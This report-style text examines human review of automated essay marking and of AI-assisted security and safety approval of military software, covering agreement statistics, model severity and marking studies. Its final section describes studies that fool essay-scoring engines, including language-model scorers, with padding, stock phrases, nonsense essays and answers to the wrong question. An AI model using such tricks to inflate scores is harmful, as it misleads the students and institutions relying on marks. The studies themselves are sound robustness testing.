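# Human review of AI essay marking and of AI safety judgements on military software

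## How essays are marked and how military software is approved

Human review means that a person checks a machine's judgement and has the power to change it. AI systems now mark student essays and do part of the work of deciding whether software may run on military networks. Trained people used to make both kinds of judgement alone, and AI systems are now used at particular points in the existing procedures. Schools, examination boards and armed forces have to decide how much human review to keep. Whether people should continue checking, and for how long while the systems are new, depends a good deal on those procedures.

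### Marking an essay

Examiners mark an essay against a rubric, a written description of what earns credit, which British exam boards call a mark scheme. A holistic rubric has a single scale, with a short description of the typical essay at each level. An analytic rubric divides the mark among qualities such as argument, organisation and grammar, and the marker adds up the parts. Both require judgement, because the marker has to decide, for example, whether an argument is well supported.

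Exam boards narrow that room through standardisation, in which markers practise on essays that senior examiners have already marked, then compare their marks with the examiners'. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's qualifications regulator Ofqual, describes markers as matching, scanning, scrutinising and evaluating. A marker can match a one-word answer against a list, but an essay calls mostly for evaluation, and Williamson notes that tasks giving students more freedom tend to be harder to mark consistently.

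In single marking, one person decides the mark. Exam boards that mark this way commonly slip essays with an agreed mark into each marker's queue and stop anyone whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones. In double marking, two people mark the same essay, ideally without seeing each other's marks. This reveals differences in severity, which is how harsh or generous a marker is on average compared with others. It also costs about twice as much, so boards often don't use it for large examinations.

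Double marking needs a rule for disagreements. A typical rule on a six-point scale averages marks that differ by no more than one point, so a 4 and a 5 become 4.5. If the gap is larger, such as between a 2 and a 5, the essay goes to a third, usually senior, marker, whose mark may replace the others or be combined with the nearer one. University departments often ask the two markers to talk until they agree. None of these rules reveals a true mark. Averaging can hide a clear mistake by combining it with a sound judgement, and discussion can favour whoever is more senior or more stubborn.

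### Three generations of automated essay scoring

Automated essay scoring is software that gives an essay a mark. It goes back to the 1960s, when the American educational researcher Ellis Page built a program called Project Essay Grade. Programs of this first generation count things: words, spelling errors, average sentence length, the rarity of the vocabulary. The developers take a set of essays that people have already marked and find the weights that best reproduce the human marks. In the simplest version the mark is a weighted sum,

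mark = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a count or measurement and each w is its weight. Suppose, with invented weights, that every essay starts at 1.5, each word adds 0.004 and each error subtracts 0.1. An essay of 500 words with six errors then scores 1.5 + 2.0 − 0.6 = 2.9, which rounds to 3. Anyone with the formula can see where the 3 came from. They can also see that the program has measured things that tend to accompany good writing, which is different from judging the writing.

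The second generation replaced the hand-picked counts with neural networks, which learn from marked essays which features of the text to use. Developers cannot easily find out which features a network has learned. The third generation uses large language models, which are already trained on vast amounts of general text. A developer can train one further on marked essays (fine-tuning) or give it the rubric and the essay in a prompt. Williamson observes that prompting is attractive because a single system might serve many tasks and groups of students, without a separate engine for each.

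Williamson compares the four resulting designs on several properties, of which these bear most on review:

| Property | Counted features | Neural network trained on marked essays | Language model fine-tuned on marked essays | Language model working from a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can fully trace how a mark arose | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same essay always gets the same output | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
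| The builders control the training data | Yes | Yes | Only the fine-tuning data | No |
| The system may learn bias from human marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The system may learn bias from other training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

These rows omit reliability because Williamson treats it as an empirical question for all four. The second row matters in practice because an auditor can inspect a weighted sum once and know how it will mark every later essay, while a prompted language model may give the same essay a 4 today and a 3 tomorrow. A reviewer who approves one of the model's marks therefore learns little about the next.

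A machine can be the main marker, one of two markers, or a check on human marking that sends doubtful cases back to a person. In England, using AI alone to decide a student's mark would break Ofqual's rules.

### Security authorisation

Approval of military software involves two judgements that people often confuse. Security authorisation concerns whether an attacker could use the system to steal data, alter it or shut something down. System safety concerns whether the system could cause death, injury or destruction by accident, with no enemy involved. A system can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, a flight-control program with strong encryption may still push the aircraft's nose down when it should push it up, and a payroll program that poses no physical danger may leak soldiers' home addresses.

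United States federal law requires agencies to protect their information systems, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Risk Management Framework (RMF) as the procedure for doing so. NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) lists seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out the military version, which covers weapons and stand-alone systems as well as office networks. In *Outpaced*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) followed an imaginary program manager taking a commercial drone swarm through the steps, and found the process much less orderly in practice than in the official outline.

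In the preparation step, the organisation assigns roles, states how much risk it will tolerate and defines the system's boundary. It also needs an authorising official, the senior government official who will eventually accept the remaining risk. Finding one can be hard. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each covering particular kinds of mission, and Carroll found no accessible directory of who covers what.

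The owner then categorises the system by the harm that would follow if its information were leaked, corrupted or unavailable. The category determines which security controls apply. A control is a safeguard, such as encrypting stored data or removing the accounts of people who leave, and NIST's catalogue contains over 1,000 of them. Carroll reports that several hundred apply to most military systems. An application written for a platform the government has already authorised may inherit more than 80 percent of its controls from that platform.

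Implementation means putting the controls in place and collecting evidence of them. The evidence ranges from automated scan results to written descriptions of office procedure. An assessor then checks whether the controls work. Automation fits most naturally here, and the Department of Defense, in its instruction, tells assessors to make maximum use of it. Human assessment is uneven. Carroll describes methods from a telephone call to a physical audit, and assessors who ask for hardware documents that do not apply to a cloud system. The assessor writes a report, and the owner draws up a plan for fixing the remaining weaknesses.

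All of this goes to the authorising official, who can grant an authority to operate (ATO), grant it with conditions, allow testing only, or refuse. An ATO is a formal decision to let the system run and accept its remaining security risk. Only government personnel can be authorising officials. A contractor may carry out the assessment, and a designated representative may help to analyse the risk, but only the official can make the decision. The official may not read the package closely. According to Carroll, one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff, and a package that looks familiar is approved more easily than one that does not, regardless of how secure the system is.

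Monitoring follows authorisation and should continue for the life of the system. Carroll finds that it rarely does. Instead, officials issue each ATO for one to three years and review the system again when it expires. Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, complained that with an ATO "everything is like a snapshot in time", while software changes with every patch. Carroll searched for official baseline data on how long the whole procedure takes and found none. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects recorded timelines of up to 36 months.

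The framework is changing. In September 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* presented as the RMF's replacement. But CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a departmental reference sheet, still listed the RMF instruction that November, and Carroll still described the RMF as the governing framework in August 2026, so the seven steps remain the best guide to what an ATO involves.

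### System safety

An ATO does not certify that software is safe. Safety engineers work to a different document, MIL-STD-882. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the current version as revision E with a first set of changes dated September 2023. The original text of revision E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an unintended event that causes death, injury, occupational illness, loss of property or environmental damage.

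The standard sorts hazards into four categories by the worst plausible result. A catastrophic mishap could involve a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. The other categories, in descending order, are critical, marginal and negligible. A negligible mishap involves a loss of less than $100,000 and no lost working day. For most equipment, engineers combine the category with a probability to rate the risk. A catastrophic mishap is a serious risk if it is unlikely but possible in the life of an item, and a medium risk if its chance is below about one in a million.

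Software fits this scheme badly because a program fails when it meets circumstances its programmers did not foresee, whereas a bolt has a failure rate that engineers can measure on other bolts. For software, the standard therefore combines the severity of the hazard with the program's degree of control over the hardware. Software has the most control when it acts autonomously and nobody and nothing can intervene before a mishap. It has less when independent safeguards can override it, and less still when it only supplies information to a person who decides. Severity and control together set the level of rigour, which is how deeply engineers must analyse and test the function. If autonomous software could cause a catastrophe, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If the software only informs a decision about the same hazard, they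 can leave out the detailed analysis of design and code.

Under the standard, software therefore needs less analysis if a person can intervene. If that person would not notice the error, the software has been analysed too little. Elsewhere, the standard cautions against relying on people. It ranks ways of reducing a hazard by effectiveness, with designing the hazard out first and procedures, training and warning signs last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone.

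Defence acquisition rules separately determine who may accept a safety risk. A representative of the people who will use the system must formally agree before anyone accepts a risk in either of the two highest bands.

Most current automation concerns security authorisation, not system safety. Carroll's proposals are typical: AI tools that put compliance documents into a standard format, AI "red teams" that continuously attack a system to find its weaknesses, and agents that fetch earlier assessments for reuse. This is because many security controls leave a trace that a machine can read, such as a setting or a log entry, whereas hazard analysis starts with someone working out how a particular vehicle or weapon might hurt people.

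Both fields rely on a distinction between verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it is right for its use. Suppose an engine alarm is specified to sound at 90 degrees. Heating the sensor and hearing the alarm at 90 verifies it. Validation must establish whether 90 degrees leaves the crew enough time to act, which testing against the specification cannot show. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, is very strong evidence for verification but not for validation. Similarly, a marking engine may apply a rubric exactly as written, but the rubric may give marks for something other than good writing.

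### Four arrangements of review

Full review means a person checks every judgement before it takes effect. For essays, a person would mark everything the machine has already marked. Williamson lists this as one possible model but notes how hard it is to add human review without losing the time the machine saved. For software, the Pentagon adopted a rule of this type in September 2026, under which a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

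In sampled review, a person checks a random sample of judgements to estimate the error rate. An exam board might pick 1,000 machine-marked essays at random and have examiners mark them again. A military assessor might pick 50 controls at random from all those an automated tool has passed, and test them by hand. If staff instead pick the cases that look odd, they may find more errors, but they will not learn how common errors are.

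In review by exception, a person sees only the unusual cases that a machine or a rule flags. A scoring engine can refer essays unlike those it was trained on to a person and let the rest through. In the ATO process, significant changes to an authorised system may have to go back to the authorising official, while minor ones do not. This kind of review depends on flagging the right cases. Carroll points out that nobody has defined "significant" precisely, and a program manager with an urgent fix has every reason to call it minor.

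A review on appeal happens only if someone affected by the judgement asks for it. In England, a student unhappy with an A-level grade can ask, usually through the school, for a review of the marking. In the American military, a program that has an authorisation to operate (ATO) from one service can ask another service to accept it, and if the second authorising official refuses, the dispute can go up to the department's chief information officer. The disputed judgement there is usually an official's, but a machine's could be appealed in the same way. Appeals mostly reveal judgements that were too harsh, because students rarely complain that their marks are too high, and a program office will not contest an approval it should not have received.

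An organisation can combine these arrangements. For example, an authorisation to operate (ATO) under the Risk Management Framework (RMF) involves full review at the start, then review by exception until it expires.

### Where the two cases differ

The most obvious difference is the number of cases. A national examination produces millions of scripts, many of them answering the same question, so an exam board can re-mark a random thousand and draw reliable conclusions about the rest. An authorising official has perhaps a few hundred systems, no two alike. But each system has many controls, and 200 systems with 300 controls each would produce 60,000 separate findings. Sampling can therefore work for the findings even where it cannot work for the final decision.

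The harm from a single error also differs. A wrong essay mark can lose a student a university place, though marks on other papers often reduce its effect. A wrong software approval can expose a whole network or, on the safety side, kill people. Wrongly refusing or delaying software can be just as harmful. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died while fixes for known faults waited for an ATO.

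An exam board can correct a wrong mark, but someone has to notice the error before the student's place goes to another applicant. An official can withdraw an ATO within a day, but that does not recover stolen data or bring back a crew that has been killed.

Finally, an essay has no correct mark independent of the judgement of qualified readers, so a machine's marks are compared with human marks that themselves disagree. Testers can check some facts about software, such as whether a server encrypts its disks. But whether the remaining risk is worth taking for a particular mission is a matter of judgement, and nobody can confirm that a mishap will happen less than once in a million times by watching a few systems for a year.

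## How closely automated essay marks match human marks

Researchers usually test a marking engine with an agreement study, in which the machine marks essays that people have already marked and the researchers measure how closely the two sets of marks match. The published results conflict. In one recent study, machines came closer than trained examiners to the agreed level of an essay. In another, a machine would have failed more than half of a set of essays that people had passed. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of statistic, because different statistics can give very different figures for the same marking.

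### Three measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the percentage of essays to which the person and the machine give the same mark. It is easy to understand but depends on the scale, since two markers will give the same mark more often on a four-point scale than on a percentage scale. Many studies also report adjacent agreement, which includes marks that differ slightly.

Correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. It measures whether the essays that get higher marks from the person also get higher marks from the machine. A constant difference between the two sets of marks doesn't affect it, so a machine that gives every essay ten marks fewer than the person does would still have a correlation of 1.

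Quadratic weighted kappa, or kappa for short, is the usual headline figure. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the person gave mark i and the machine gave mark j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected after randomly shuffling the machine's marks among the essays. The weight wᵢⱼ is (i − j)², so a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. Identical marks give a kappa of 1, and random marks give about 0.

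Suppose a person gives ten essays the marks 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, and a machine gives each essay one mark more. The two sets of marks rise in step, so the correlation is 1, but no essay gets the same mark from both, so exact agreement is 0. Kappa compares the average squared gap between the marks with the average expected by chance. The squared gap is 1 on every essay. Pairing each human mark with each machine mark gives 100 combinations, whose squared gaps add up to 220, so the average expected by chance is 2.2. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/2.2, or about 0.55. A vendor and a critic could truthfully quote figures as far apart as 1 and 0 for the same marks.

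The same formula can be rearranged as

κ = 2r·sₕ·sₘ / (sₕ² + sₘ² + d²)

where sₕ and sₘ are the standard deviations (the spread) of the human and machine marks, and d is the gap between their averages. Kappa falls if the machine ranks essays differently, if it spreads its marks more or less widely than the person does, or if its severity differs. It also depends on which essays the researchers chose. If the human marks in the example had been spread evenly from 1 to 6, the same one-mark error would have produced a kappa of about 0.85. A set that mixes very weak and very strong writers therefore makes any marker look better.

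### The benchmarks of 2012

In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, ran the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), in which teams competed to reproduce human marks on school essays. Most studies since have used the competition's English dataset and often measured agreement by kappa alone, according to Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, 2026). The best systems trained on that dataset had reached a kappa of about 0.82 by 2022.

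Also in 2012, David Williamson (not the Williamson of the Ofqual paper) and colleagues proposed thresholds for accepting machine marking in a high-stakes test. Kappa between machine and human marks should be at least 0.70, the level at which the machine's marks account for about half the variation in the human marks. Kappa should also be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers. The machine's average mark should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. The machine in the worked example fails on kappa, and its average is 1.3 standard deviations too high.

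### Similar rankings, different severity

The limit on average marks matters because language models differ far more in how severely they mark essays than in how they rank them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen in a pre-registered audit, for which Sunkavalli fixed his hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data. The models marked 2,377 essays at least three times each. Of these, 977 were practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, which is marked from 0 to 1,000, and the other 1,400 came from ASAP.

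On the Brazilian essays, all twelve models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed by as much as 219 points. Meta's Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest correlation, averaged 147 points below the human marks.

That standard is weak. The marks came from websites that correct practice essays, with one score per essay and no record of who gave it, so the websites may have been generous. However, the 219-point gap between the models does not depend on these marks. The ASAP essays also allow a comparison with trained markers, two of whom marked each essay independently. Their average marks differed by 1 percent of the scale or less. The averages of the 11 models still available were spread over 15 to 33 percent of the scale, and all were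 lower than the human average.

Harsh marking does the most harm at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian scale, 56 percent of all essays passed on the human mark but would have failed on the mark from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then corrected the model's average using 100 human-marked essays, which cut that share to 10 percent. But another 16 percent of all essays now passed on the model's mark and failed on the human one, so the two disagreed on whether about a quarter of the essays should pass. On one ASAP set, the share of all essays that one human marker passed and an uncorrected model failed ranged from 11 to 86 percent, depending on the model. When a second trained marker took the model's place, the share was 4 percent.

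This kind of correction needs few human-marked essays. Ten reduced the typical error across the models from 191 points to 167, and 100 reduced it to 160. The remaining error comes mostly from disagreement about particular essays, which adjusting the average cannot remove.

Language models sometimes mark more generously than humans. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university. Each version was tested in four set-ups: with the essay and rubric alone, with a run of essays in one continuous chat, with human marks as guidance, and with human marks plus the markers' feedback. The human average was 66.1. ChatGPT's average was higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and set-up, by up to 7.3 marks,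 though one of those differences was not statistically significant. The exception was GPT-5.1 with the essay and rubric alone, which averaged 3.6 marks below the human average. Both versions gave their most generous marks in the continuous chat, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

Sunkavalli also tested for halo, the tendency of a marker's overall impression to influence the separate marks for grammar, argument and so on. His planned comparison suggested that the models might show more halo than trained people, but they showed less when he repeated the test with models and people marking the same ASAP essays on the same criteria. He regards the question as unresolved. Asking the models to mark each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

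### Marks squeezed towards the middle

The average mark can look right even when individual marks are badly wrong. ChatGPT's overall marks for single bioscience essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. In Kay and colleagues' statistical model, an essay that a person marked at 50 would get about 66 from ChatGPT, and one marked at 80 would get about 67.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found the same narrowing of marks in a larger study. They gave 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 20 percent of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and reported results on the other 608. When the human marks for two assignments differed by ten, the machine marks typically differed by only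 2.5 to 3. On average, the models marked first-class work about 12 marks lower than humans did, and work that humans marked below 50 about 12 marks higher.

Some of this squeeze would appear even if the machine marked perfectly, because of regression to the mean. Any single human mark depends partly on luck, and an essay with a very low mark is more likely than most to have been marked harshly, so any second marker would tend to give it a higher mark. Sunkavalli checked for this effect on the ASAP essays by sorting them on one person's marks and then comparing the models' marks with another person's. The squeeze persisted on two of the four sets, was absent on one, and reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives.

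Corsi and colleagues could not run that check because they had only one mark per assignment, but luck is unlikely to explain their whole result. If markers' errors are independent, a perfect marker would on average shrink a ten-mark gap to ten times the correlation between two human markers. The lowest such correlation they cite for comparable university marking is 0.47, which would leave a gap of nearly five marks, but the models left three at most.

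The researchers also stretched the machine marks to match the wider spread of the human marks. This raised kappa but also increased the average error, because stretching the marks magnified every mistake along with the real differences between essays.

### Changes of version, prompt and institution

A model's severity can change when its supplier replaces it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in all five:

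| Change | Shift in average mark (scale of 0 to 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen results fall by 133 points with no change in the writing. Kappa also changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would shift while kappa stayed the same. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays would usually reveal the four larger shifts, but detecting the smallest takes about 100 essays. This check requires access to the old version, and one supplier withdrew Sonnet 4 during the audit.

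Repeated marks from an unchanged model vary much less. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, at the setting that minimises random variation. The degree class stayed the same for 87 to 99 percent of the assignments, depending on the model. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated marks made a model more consistent but did not bring it up to human accuracy, because averaging does not correct a model's tendency to mark harshly.

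The prompt also affects accuracy. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts per model, varying how much of the rubric they supplied, whether they described the usual spread of marks, and whether the model marked criterion by criterion. The choice of prompt changed Gemini's typical error by 3.3 marks and GPT's by 0.7. No prompt was best for all three models. Supplying the university's full rubric did not make any model more accurate, and it made Gemini less accurate. Explicitly warning the models against squeezing marks together did not improve accuracy either.

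With the prompts fixed, the best kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT was the strongest single model by kappa at Cambridge and the weakest at Manchester Metropolitan. The University of Cambridge's press summary, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, says AI matched the human degree class around half the time. The rate ranged from 34 percent at Manchester Metropolitan to 63 percent at Cambridge.

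The mix of grades explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester and Cambridge. The models do best on essays in the middle range, and Cambridge might have had more of these, so Corsi and colleagues reweighted the results as if the universities had awarded the same mix of grades. The rest of the difference could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking, and the data cannot separate these. A university that relies on another university's trial is therefore taking a considerable risk.

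### Machines that came closer than examiners

The strongest result for automated marking comes from the *Test de connaissance du français* (TCF), which certifies people's French for purposes such as immigration and citizenship. Wilkens and colleagues, one of whom works for the body that runs the test, built eight systems around CamemBERT, a French language model, and trained them on 27,683 essays answering 852 questions. Two people had marked each essay on the six-level European scale, from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native writers.

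On that collection the human raters did better than the machines. Their kappa was 0.91, against 0.88 or 0.89 for the machines, and their exact agreement was 75 percent, against at most 60 percent. But the comparison was circular, because the raters' marks had helped set the reference level. The researchers therefore used a separate set of 961 essays, each marked by between 9 and 55 raters. The table compares the best system with two raters picked at random for each essay.

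| Marker | Kappa with the agreed level | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Best automated system | 0.92 | 67% |
| First human rater | 0.88 | 59% |
| Second human rater | 0.89 | 65% |

The human raters' marks still formed a small part of the reference, which if anything favoured the raters. The machine's lead is real but modest. Even the best system put a third of the essays at the wrong level, nearly always by one level. The kappa is also high partly because the test covers everyone from beginners to native speakers.

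### How far human markers agree

The French raters agreed well by the standards of essay marking. In the larger TCF collection, two raters chose the same level for 51 percent of essays and were two levels apart on 3 percent. In the ASAP sets that Sunkavalli used, the correlation between the two trained markers ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. Corsi and colleagues cite two studies of degree-level work. Correlations between first and second markers of compulsory psychology units ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 in Dracup (1997), and correlations between blind pairs of university examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 in Laming (1990).

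In *Marking the markers* (Rutherford, Pritchard and colleagues, 2026), six academics with between 0 and 27 years' experience re-marked 25 bioscience essays, apparently from the same assignment that ChatGPT marked. Their overall marks for an essay often spanned 10 percentage points or more, and their marks on single criteria sometimes spanned more than 20. The group never began with a clear consensus. One academic said they largely agreed on the feedback but differed over the mark. These ranges are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's errors, because six people will always cover a wider range than two. If marks are normally distributed, a range of 10 points among six people means that a typical pair differs by four or five.

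Disagreement among human markers limits how accurate any machine can appear when its marks are compared with theirs. Each human mark can be modelled as the essay's true quality plus a random error. If different markers' errors are independent and about equally large, the highest correlation that any marker, human or machine, can have with a single person is the square root of the correlation between two people. For example, if two people's marks correlate at 0.62, a perfect marker would correlate with each person at only 0.79, which is still higher than their correlation with each other.

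A machine can beat the level of agreement between two human markers simply by being more consistent than they are, without detecting anything they missed. On the ASAP set where human markers correlated at 0.62, one of Sunkavalli's models reached 0.69.

Nobody can interpret a machine's correlation with human marks without knowing how reliable the human marks were. GPT's correlation with the Cambridge marks was 0.67. If two Cambridge markers would have correlated at 0.47, the highest correlation GPT could be expected to reach is 0.69, and GPT came close. If they would have correlated at 0.93, the limit is 0.96 and GPT fell well short. Corsi and colleagues had only one agreed mark per assignment, so they took their figures for agreement between human markers from older studies of other work. The best single model's correlation was 0.43 at Manchester and 0.46 at Nottingham, which is poor on either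 assumption.

Averaging marks from more people raises the highest correlation an automated system can reach with the human mark, because random human errors mostly cancel out. If nine people's marks correlate at 0.62 in pairs, their average has a reliability of 0.94, and a perfect marker would correlate with it at 0.97. This helps to explain why the French systems looked better against the large panel than against two raters.

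### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Writing | Preparation of the machine | Human reference | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkens and colleagues | French certification essays | Training on thousands of marked essays from the test | 9 to 55 raters per essay | Kappa 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Corsi and colleagues | Psychology assignments at three universities | Prompt only | One moderated mark | Best kappa 0.35 to 0.62 |
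| Sunkavalli | Brazilian practice essays | Prompt only | One website score | Kappa 0.18 to 0.38 |
| Kay and colleagues | First-year bioscience essays | Prompt, sometimes with human marks as guidance | One marker | Averages from 3.6 marks below to 7.3 above |

The task probably accounts for much of the difference. A language certificate measures command of the language, and error frequency alone correlated at −0.79 with the French level. Psychology lecturers judge knowledge and argument, and nearly all their students can write competently. The range of ability also matters, because a wider range inflates kappa. The best French system gave 67 percent of essays the correct level out of six, and the Cambridge models gave up to 63 percent the correct degree class out of five. On that measure, the two results look much closer than their kappas of 0.92 and 0.62 suggest.

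Structured tasks also improve agreement. *Beyond Red Pen*, a comparison on dermatology students' reflective assignments, reported correlations between ChatGPT and human markers of 0.68 and 0.73 on two components and 0.99 on the total. The large gap between the component and total correlations is a reason for caution. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had GPT-4o and four instructors mark 20 handwritten physics answers. GPT-4o agreed with the instructors about as well as they agreed with one another, though less well on middling answers that called for partial credit. Agreement was higher with a detailed checklist than with broader descriptions, but the checklist was used on a different ten answers, which may explain some of the gain.

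The other large difference is training on local marks. The French systems were trained on thousands of essays marked by the test's own raters, while the models in the British and Brazilian studies had to infer a standard from a prompt. Corsi and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2023 experiment, in which a GPT model reached a kappa of 0.39 on English learners' essays when given only instructions, and 0.62 once the researchers added measurements of the language. Including some human marks in the prompt seems to be a weak substitute for training, since it brought only a small and inconsistent improvement when Kay and colleagues tried it.

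Newer models have since replaced those used in all the prompt-based studies, so the exact figures will soon be out of date. Newer models did not consistently match human marks more closely. Nova 2 Lite agreed with the Brazilian marks much better than Nova Lite, but Sonnet 4.6 agreed less well than Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant performed similarly on the bioscience essays. A model can become more capable in general without its severity moving closer to that of a particular exam board.

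Comparative judgement avoids marks altogether. A judge looks at two pieces of writing and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. In a common version of the model, the chance that essay A beats essay B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the essays' positions on the scale. A judge's severity doesn't affect the choice, because a harsh judge is equally harsh on both essays. No More Marking, a British company, now uses AI as well as people for the judging. *The black box of AI assessment*, by its director of education, Christodoulou, and its chief executive, Wheadon, describes the company's own projects. The company sells the service, so independent trials would carry more weight. The percentage of choices on which AI and people agree is also not comparable with a kappa, because a coin toss would agree half the time and the percentage rises if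 many pairs contain one obviously better essay. A school that wants grades must still decide where on the scale each grade begins, and therefore how severe to be.

### What agreement leaves open

Automated marks can agree closely with human marks without being valid, that is, without measuring the ability they are supposed to measure. Corsi and colleagues calculated 33 features of each assignment, nearly all of them linguistic, such as variety of vocabulary and sentence complexity. The human marks were reliably associated with five of these features and the combined machine marks with 20. The machine marks may therefore have depended on style where the lecturers' marks depended on content. The correlations don't prove this, since students who understand a subject may also write about it in more elaborate sentences. Wilkens and colleagues found clearer cases, in which their best system put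 essays at A1 because of many spelling errors, although human raters had placed them two levels higher for fluency and syntax. Separate tests are needed to find out whether students can exploit these patterns, or whether some groups lose marks because of them.

Agreement studies also don't show which mark is right when the human and automated marks differ. In Corsi and colleagues' data, all three models' marks fell on the same side of the human mark on 63 percent of assignments, compared with the 19 percent expected if their errors were independent. The researchers conclude that the models share a flaw, and that this is why averaging their marks brought no reliable gain. But the same pattern would appear if the models were accurate and the human marker was erratic. The models' errors remained strongly correlated after the researchers allowed for the human mark, which would happen under either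 explanation. The severe squeezing of marks makes a shared flaw likely overall, but it does not show whether the lecturer or the models misjudged a particular essay.

To find out, someone would have to give the disputed essays to several examiners who have seen neither mark. Kay and colleagues suggest, for a similar reason, that future studies compare machines with a consensus human mark. Reaching a consensus is slow. The six academics who re-marked the bioscience essays needed about 45 minutes for each one.

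## What makes automated essay marking go wrong

A machine can agree closely with human markers for the wrong reasons. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between human marks and essay length in one set of essays. A program that only counted words would therefore have ranked those essays about as well as a second trained marker often does. It would do well in an agreement study because the students were writing for human readers and those with more to say usually wrote more, but it would fail once students learned to pad their essays.

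Researchers look for such faults by changing one thing and having the essay marked again. They might repeat every paragraph of the essay, or change only the description of its author. Apart from random variation, any difference between the two marks must come from the change, so researchers don't need to know the correct mark. The method suits machines, which can mark the second version with no memory of the first. A person would recognise the essay, so researchers have to give the two versions to different markers, which makes such tests of people slower and rarer.

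### Padding, nonsense and hidden instructions

Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests, tested early on whether its own scoring engine, e-rater, could be fooled. For "Stumping e-rater" (2002), Donald Powers and colleagues told writing experts how the engine worked and invited them to write essays that would get the wrong mark. The experts were better at getting marks that were too high than too low. Repeating paragraphs and using stock phrases such as "on the other hand" both inflated marks.

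In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turns a few keywords into grammatical, ornate but meaningless essays. Commercial marking engines gave some of these essays high marks. ETS researchers later developed a filter to detect BABEL essays.

Language models seem harder to fool with padding. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system in which GPT-5 models pick out features of an answer and a conventional formula turns them into a mark from 1 to 5. They used 545 short answers about handling situations such as a quarrel in a project team. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average mark from 3.11 to 2.82. In an earlier study they cite, the same trick raised another neural system's marks by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario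 made answers 77 percent longer but left the average almost unchanged. Adding one memorised sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average by 0.17.

Answers to the wrong question lost marks, but not always enough. When the researchers paired answers with a question testing a different skill, the average mark fell to 1.69, but only 35 percent received the lowest mark. When the wrong question tested the same skill, the average was 2.38. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and the answers averaged only 54 words, so the results may not apply to full essays.

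Human markers may reward length more than language models do. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* reports a typical correlation of 0.42 between a model's marks and essay length, compared with 0.73 for human marks. Longer essays may be better, or human markers may be too impressed by them. Testing this would require giving padded and unpadded versions of the same essays to different markers.

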